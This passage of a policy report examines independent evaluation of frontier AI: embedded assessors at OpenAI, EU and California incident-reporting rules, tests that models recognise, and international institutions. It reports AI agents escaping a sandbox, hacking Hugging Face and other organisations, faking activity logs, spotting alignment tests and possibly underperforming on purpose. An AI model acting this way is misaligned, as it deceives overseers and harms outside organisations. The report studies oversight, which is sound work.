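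METR had disclosed those ties itself, and its reviews since then have included criticism of Anthropic. That answers the charge of bias fairly well, but evaluators still lack authority. An evaluator who works at a company by invitation has to consider whether the next report will end that invitation. A legislature could remove that worry by giving evaluators a right of entry, and it could also set rules on conflicts of interest. Finding enough qualified people with no ties to the industry would be harder, because the field is small and much of the expertise comes from working in it.

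### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Altman promised the same kind of access in September, but OpenAI has so far delivered less. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside the company. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

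Apollo has the largest announced team. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

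The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are narrower. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it set them out in unusual detail:

- The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models and selected internal tests of alignment.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests it made and which OpenAI refused.
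- OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce accepts no fee.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report without redactions.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme and thought the four organisations were well chosen, but argued that it fell short of what Altman had pledged. Transluce agrees about its own part, writing that its access is not comparable to "employee-like"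 access.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, she said. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, some of OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and others had failed to understand it. Access to Slack matters because an evaluator is much more likely to discover this from messages between colleagues than from a safety document.

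OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first point is true and supports the call, because if every company negotiates its own terms with every evaluator, "sufficient access" will mean whatever the company agreed to. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The programme may well fulfil that pledge, but such a general pledge is easy to keep.

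### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires some testing of models offered in the European Union. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

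These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The much-reported delay to the AI Act comes from an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by what a system is used for (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

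The commitment to independent evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before putting the model on the market, and has qualified independent evaluators test it. The two main exceptions to independent testing are when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

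The eight EU countries that signed the call at its launch were asking companies for something EU law had partly required for a year. This makes the demand look less ambitious in the EU than in Kenya or Australia. But the call goes further than the Act by asking for independent evaluation without exceptions, and the EU's rules do not settle who judges whether an evaluator's access is sufficient. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access for them, an authority METR lacks.

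EU law also leaves the release decision with the company, since the Commission does not license models in advance. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release, which works for a product with a dangerous flaw but is of limited use if someone has already published the model for download.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of behaviour is only informative if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models do. The Institute ran alignment tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

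The figure counts how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it was sure of this or changed its behaviour because of it. If the model wonders about tests just as often when it is working for a customer, it may still behave the same way in both settings. The problem arises if it can tell the two settings apart and acts on the difference. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being tested and overseen affects what they do. Anthropic also lists, among the limitations of its risk report, that such awareness could be more common than it believes.

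Behaviour tests are still useful when a model fails them. The models in the UK Institute's and OpenAI's hacking exercises misbehaved even though they were being tested. Passing a test is now weaker evidence that a model behaves well, which is a problem because companies need a pass before a release.

Testers can make the tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real use, although more capable models will probably get better at spotting these too. They can examine a model's internal workings for signs that it is treating a situation as a test, which requires far more access than a customer has. They can also rely less on staged situations. For example, two of the four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI are about whether training rewarded subversion and whether models have attempted it during real work inside the company. Tests of ability are less affected,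 because a model that recognises a hacking exercise still has to solve it, but they would understate a model's ability if it deliberately did badly.

### Models that never leave the company

Developers often use new models internally long before releasing them to the public, and sometimes never release them. According to Anthropic's risk report, the company's most capable model as of 15 July was "Model 2", which it used only internally. A duty to test models before public release would not have applied to it.

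METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published a week after the call, makes the case in more detail. Some of the worst risks may arise inside the company, where a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. The damage may be done before an outsider receives the finished model. Apollo gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

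The leaders' wording can be read more broadly than the press coverage suggested. They wrote "pre-deployment", and a company that gives a model to its own engineers has deployed it. A government could therefore read the demand as covering internal use, which is the better reading if the aim is to keep AI under human control. The EU's AI Act is unclear on whether internal use is covered. Its duties generally apply to models placed on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses, but the next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

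Companies have a serious objection to outside tests before every internal use. Engineers constantly make new versions of a model, and waiting for an evaluator each time would halt research. A more practical approach is to examine the company at regular intervals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies released in between. Anthropic also reviews models itself before deploying them internally. Both arrangements are voluntary, and in METR's exercise the companies approved which private information could appear in the public report.

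### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was an outside evaluation based only on the company's internal version of that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new access, and the older terms allowed it to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

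Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

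METR had also accepted an earlier conclusion from Anthropic while rejecting the argument for it. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's evidence alone would probably have led it to disagree that the risk from automated research was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

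A sceptic could say that this kind of evaluation changes nothing, because the evaluator broadly agrees with the company's verdict and the model stays in use.

Without METR, the public would have had no way of knowing that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the models' limits. When an evaluator says a model is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, governments have reason to prepare, because that will stop being true when a more capable model arrives. Governments that want a verdict that doesn't depend on a model being weak will need evaluators who can see the training and monitoring for themselves, and better methods than anyone had in October.

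## Common standards, incident reports and access to expertise

The call's second demand, addressed to governments, is for common standards, shared incident reports and access to expertise in every region. The three parts depend on one another. An official in Nairobi or Oslo can learn little from METR's review of Anthropic without a comparable review of OpenAI, reports of incidents between reviews, and a colleague who understands both the reviews and the reports.

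### What a common testing standard would fix

Suppose two institutes test how well the same model can break into computers. One gives the model ten attempts at each exercise and a good set of tools, and the other gives it one attempt and no tools. They might report success rates of 60% and 20% without either making a mistake. A common standard would have to specify which abilities to test (hacking, help with biological weapons and automated AI research are the usual candidates), how to run and score the tests, and what counts as a pass. The pass mark is the hardest part because it depends on how much risk a society will accept, which testers can't measure.

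The leaders asked governments to "further develop" common standards because there was earlier work to build on. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit and that October published guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's eleven points include testing models, partly with outside testers, and sharing information about incidents, so it already covered much of what the call requested three years later. But the code is voluntary and doesn't specify particular tests or a pass mark. Since 2025, companies have been able to report how they apply the code using a common questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. This makes their answers easier to compare, although they are still self-reported.

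At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each framework would state when the risk from a model would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that point.

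Several of them did publish frameworks, with thresholds they chose themselves. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it has a stake in the finding, but at least Anthropic's own policy documents show the change.

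California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must describe their thresholds, their use of outside assessors and how they manage risks from internal use. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for these measures and only required companies to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the state recommended setting baseline standards itself, which would need new legislation.

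### The network of institutes

Governments do much of their joint technical work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped "safety" from the name when they renamed it after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

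In July 2026 the network finished its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a practical manual for tests that a computer marks, often using another AI model. It advises testers to decide beforehand what they want to measure, check that the questions measure it, and compare a sample of the automatic marks with human ones. It also deals with the problem of the two institutes. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but when they want to know the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the instructions to each model, because a prompt that works poorly for a model can hide an ability.

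The manual covers much less than the standard the leaders seem to have in mind. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it contains no pass mark. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and how a model tends to behave, all of which mattered in the Hugging Face break-in that same month. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will look at agents next.

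The network has an advantage over the call because it includes the United States, which did not sign the call. The manual builds mainly on a draft by the American standards agency, NIST, so signatories that want common tests are already using American work. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

### Incident reporting in the EU and California

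In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September, and New York and Illinois later passed laws that define a reportable incident in the same words as California's.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act doesn't set these developers a deadline in days, but the Code of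 Practice does so for its signatories and adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

California uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law means by this more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for instance one in which a model helps to make a biological weapon.
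- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

The two regimes differ on most of the practical points as well:

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
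|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| How fast | Under the code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
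| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| Who else may see it | Regulators outside the EU, if they have a confidentiality arrangement | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |

Under California's definition, if spies copied the complete weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell the state under the first category, and probably not under the others. The EU code treats the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

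About every three months, large developers must send California's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This gives the state information that the incident rules would miss, but only if the company has made an assessment.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

Under California law, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require deaths, injuries or enormous damage, and the break-in caused none of these. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the remaining category in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence didn't settle it. They also thought the law's exclusion for tests designed to bring out the behaviour probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was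 measuring hacking in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company. (The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.) They expected the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to meet, since the damage was so limited.

METR's August report added a little to the evidence of deception. Mission Local notes that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, although METR's team had rarely seen them trying to fool people. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm could say that the break-in demonstrated catastrophic risk. The state disagreed. On 10 August a deputy director in its emergency office told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

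The EU case is closer. Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, so a lawyer would have to argue that the damage to its servers was serious harm to property, or that the agents' access to its data breached rules protecting fundamental rights, such as those on personal data. The code is easier to apply because it explicitly lists cyberattacks. But a company could argue that a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's definition. It could also argue that the Act mainly concerns models on the market, while most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The second argument is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a product.

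Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. On balance, OpenAI probably owed the AI Office a report, though mainly because of which models happened to be running.

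If both duties applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected the activity to Hugging Face, the EU code's deadline would have been 25 July and California's 4 August. Hugging Face had already published its own account on 16 July. Any deadline counted from the developer's discovery would have fallen later than that, so the value of a report would have been in its detail. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before.

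In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed a similar incident, in which an agent was on the internet without permission. A report of that near miss might have done more good than any report in July, but neither regime required one. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses and that the code mentions them in three places, as a reason for a company to reassess its own risks.

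OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, according to Bastians and Herbosch, and a spokesperson quoted by KQED said it had also told law enforcement and other authorities. The AI Office could not yet have penalised a failure to report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. It sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the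 Commission's vice-president for technology, explained the requests with a sentence from the call, that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control.

Two other incidents show how uncertain the EU's threshold is. OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, though on Hennis's reading the takeover hardly meets the definition. It filed none for an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission as saying that the AI Office knew of that incident and was in touch with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

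California may lower its threshold. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting.

### Confidentiality and the case for sharing

A full report on the break-in would have described software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. If it had gone to thirty governments, officials in any of them could have leaked it, and several intelligence services might have preferred to exploit the flaws. This risk is the most serious objection to sharing. Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an honest account of a failed test reveals something about how they train and test their models. And if a report leads to a fine or a lawsuit, a company's safest course is to avoid looking too closely for incidents.

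The EU code partly addresses that last worry. Its signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This makes it easier to report a doubtful case, and may be why OpenAI reported the wiki, but it does not prevent lawsuits over the facts in the report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws also set a minimum for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing less.

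Their main argument for sharing incident reports is that it makes better use of work already done. Most of the work is over once a company has investigated and written its report, but the report achieves little in a state agency that lacks the staff or powers to act on it. Other developers may have the weakness that the report describes. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their own systems had got into outside organisations. Much of what people understood about the July break-in also came from outside researchers, who could analyse it only because two companies had published accounts.

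California's law strongly favours secrecy. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out information that companies label as trade secrets. From 2027 the emergency office will produce a yearly summary without names. Because there are so few frontier developers, this summary will either identify the company or omit most of what made the incident worth reporting. The law does not list any foreign government as a recipient of the reports.

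Under Article 78(5) of the AI Act, the Commission and EU countries may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if both sides have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision. The provision is the closest existing arrangement to the shared reporting in the call. The signatories of the Paris Call returned to the subject in November. The EU also wants its reporting to fit with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), but the monitor relies on news coverage and so misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

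The security objection is a good reason to withhold the details of a flaw until someone has fixed it, but not to withhold the fact that agents escaped, how long they went unnoticed or which safeguard failed. A workable system could send those facts to every participating government within days and give the technical report only to the few people who have to repair the flaw. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a similar division for test results, in which evaluators should publish their purpose and methods but withhold weapons-related data and ways of defeating safeguards.

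### Countries that cannot test for themselves

Anyone can download Inspect or Moonshot, two free programs that come with large collections of public tests for AI models. A ministry in Nairobi or Pretoria could install one this week and test a commercial chatbot, but it would learn rather little about severe risks. The network's manual warns that frontier models may score so highly on a public test that the test no longer distinguishes between them, and that the questions may have been in a model's training data. The ministry would also have only a customer's access to the finished product.

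To do better, it would need the model earlier and with fewer restrictions, and the developer decides who gets such access. Britain can offer developers something in return because its AI Security Institute has specialists and a record of useful findings. When the institute showed in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, other governments took notice. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many were extremely interested in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A country without an AI industry or an institute has little to bargain with. It also has trouble building expertise, because people learn this work largely by doing it on models the country can't get.

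The risks still reach Kenya and South Africa. Their banks, hospitals and ministries can buy the same models as everyone else, and a swarm of agents looking for exposed passwords can target systems in any country. Some problems may also be easier to miss from London or San Francisco. A safeguard that works in English can be weaker in Kiswahili or isiZulu, and developers have less commercial reason to check. In 2025, institutes in the network tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili.

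Kenya is the network's only African member. South Africa does not belong to it, so for President Ramaphosa the clause on access is a request for something his country lacks, while President Ruto's government has at least a seat. Both also have a defensive interest, because if common standards become a condition for selling or buying AI, a country that cannot run the tests will have to accept the judgment of one that can.

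Governments have so far offered mostly advice. France's institute has published a free guide for evaluators with little money, which sensibly recommends that they first settle which decision a test is meant to inform, then start with cheap tests and test further only where those show something. Closer cooperation has been mainly with countries that can contribute their own staff and money. The Australian Government (2026) signed an agreement with Britain in May to share information on AI risks, exchange testing methods and do joint research. Britain and Germany announced that they would cooperate on research, testing and standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

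Even a rich country like Germany can take years to build its own capacity. Governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 declared that they would support the creation of safety institutes. Germany formally decided to set one up two years later, on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The Netherlands, which is also planning an institute, is represented in the network only through the EU.

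The leaders wrote that governments should "ensure" access, but they attached no budget to it. Even with funding, twenty separate institutes would compete for the same few specialists. It would be more realistic for several African countries to share a regional institute, and for their staff to join the joint tests that the network already runs. Sharing results would cost least. Under Article 78(5), the Commission could share what the AI Office learns about a model with a partner country such as Kenya or South Africa, but that country would first need a regulator to receive the information and a confidentiality agreement.

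## An international institution and capability thresholds

A confidentiality agreement like the one Kenya would need with the European Commission links only two regulators. If twenty countries all wanted to share information with one another, they would need 190 such agreements. A single institution could replace them. The leaders want UN member states to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

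These powers are modest. An institution could enable verification by publishing methods and training inspectors, while leaving states to inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The power to convene states would let it call meetings but give it no say in what the states decide. The power to set standards goes furthest, although the leaders do not say whether the standards would be binding.

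### A meeting or a summons

The NTB summary printed with Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's article wrongly described the meeting of states as a summons for those that cross the agreed limits. A body that issued such summonses would be a different kind of institution.

If an American company found that its new model could help design a virus that does not exist in nature, the institution in NTB's version would summon the United States to explain itself. In the leaders' version, it would invite all its members, including the United States, to discuss what the model can do.

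A summons makes sense only if a state has broken an obligation. Governments would first have to agree on obligations, then find evidence that ties a state to the breach, and then give that state some reason to turn up. A meeting requires only a reliable report that a model has reached a certain level. It also fits the facts better, since companies build these models and a government may learn about a new ability at the same time as everybody else. Countries with frontier developers would also find a meeting easier to accept, because under NTB's version they would be the ones summoned every time. (Whether the United States and China would join even the milder kind of body is doubtful.)

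However, a meeting can end without a decision, and the leaders don't suggest what the states should decide. The states might ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly, warn hospitals and power companies to patch their software, or press the developer to delay a release. They would also need a rule for later models that cross the same threshold, because competitors usually catch up within months and ministers will not meet in New York each time.

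### The nuclear comparison

On 24 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). People who want an international AI institution often have the nuclear example in mind, particularly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957.

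The IAEA has versions of all three powers. It publishes reactor safety standards, which countries do not have to follow at home, though many have copied them into their own laws. It verifies that states without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build any. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these states declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count, weigh, seal and film it. If material is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council. The agency also passes on warnings. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify others of any nuclear accident that could affect another country.

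The nuclear comparison works best for the physical ingredients. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few facilities can make, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. In both cases the same ingredient has civilian and dangerous uses, so a complete ban would sacrifice too many civilian uses, and governments need a way to tell the two apart. Inspectors also need only to detect cheating, not make it impossible. A seal on a uranium container will not stop a determined government from opening it, but it shows that somebody did. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI chips likewise need protection that reveals tampering, because no chip could withstand every attack by a state.

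The comparison is much weaker for the model itself. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, a figure based on physics, but no amount of computation corresponds to one dangerous model. A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. An inspector who has accounted for every chip in a country therefore still does not know where the copies are, whereas accounting for all the plutonium would complete the inspection.

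An AI agency would also have to inspect powerful countries that the IAEA mostly exempts. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require full inspections of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, among them the United States and China. If an AI agency had the same exemption, it would leave out the countries where companies train most frontier models. It would therefore have to start with those countries. Nobody has managed to do this for nuclear weapons, except through a few treaties between Washington and Moscow.

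Speed is also a problem. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it took more than three and a half years to open. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, because they had been checking the sites that Iraq declared. Governments then negotiated wider inspection rights in a 1997 protocol, which each state may accept or refuse. If Amodei is right that a group of agents could take over the internet by September 2027, an institution that took this long to set up and improve would come too late.

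### A health body without inspectors

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a better model than the IAEA for the power to convene. The WHO has no inspectors who can enter a country against the government's will. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement, a government that detects an outbreak must assess whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general can then convene a committee of experts and, after hearing its advice, declare an international emergency.

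This threshold works without a number. Officials in different countries may weigh an outbreak differently, but they answer the same questions. Governments could write similar questions for AI, such as whether a model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could, whether the effects could reach other countries, and whether anyone could undo a release. Answering them takes judgement, but a government could start using them within months.

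The analogy with the WHO fails because outbreaks are easier to detect than new AI capabilities. Doctors, laboratories and journalists notice an outbreak even if the government would rather they didn't, and the WHO is allowed to use their reports. A new capability inside a company's data centre has no effects that outsiders would notice. Unless the developer reports it or an outside evaluator has access, the institution will not know that it should call a meeting.

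Committees of experts can also hesitate. The WHO's committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but was divided, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January. A week is fast by diplomatic standards, but OpenAI's agents needed less than that in July to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers. A body of this kind could therefore help governments prepare for the next incident but could hardly interrupt one under way.

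### The UN's scientific panel

The leaders want to build on "existing international mechanisms" but do not name them. They most likely mean two bodies that the UN General Assembly created on 26 August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both mandates fall well short of the three powers.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular subjects. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can write that safeguards are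 falling behind but cannot tell governments which test to require. Members work from existing research, and the resolution gives them no right to examine a model or demand a company's logs.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Tony Oweke, who used to represent a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the panel with the scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity. He writes that governments need assessments they can use politically, and that scientists need enough independence from governments to be credible. The climate panel is an encouraging precedent for producing evidence, but less so for prompting quick action. Governments have had its reports since 1990, and emissions kept rising for decades.

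The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The members also describe a difficulty for anyone setting a threshold, which is that governments need evidence before they act, but it may be too late once the evidence is clear. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

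On 21 September, the day Støre and Stubb launched the call, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. In it, Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. All three conditions had come together that summer. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is more precise than anything in the call and would be a reasonable starting point for a threshold. The panel also moved quickly, publishing an unedited version of the brief two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but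 it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is a conference open to every government, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. The resolution allows it two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with delegations from 163 countries according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In September its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw agreement emerging:

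- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit.
- Human rights matter throughout an AI system's life, and children need particular protection.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four deals with capability thresholds or verification. Three legal scholars who read the governments' statements similarly found many requests for coordination but very little about a forum that could keep AI from endangering peace or security (*Dialogue as Governance*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026). They thought the Dialogue was more likely to produce commitments on access to the technology, which most countries want.

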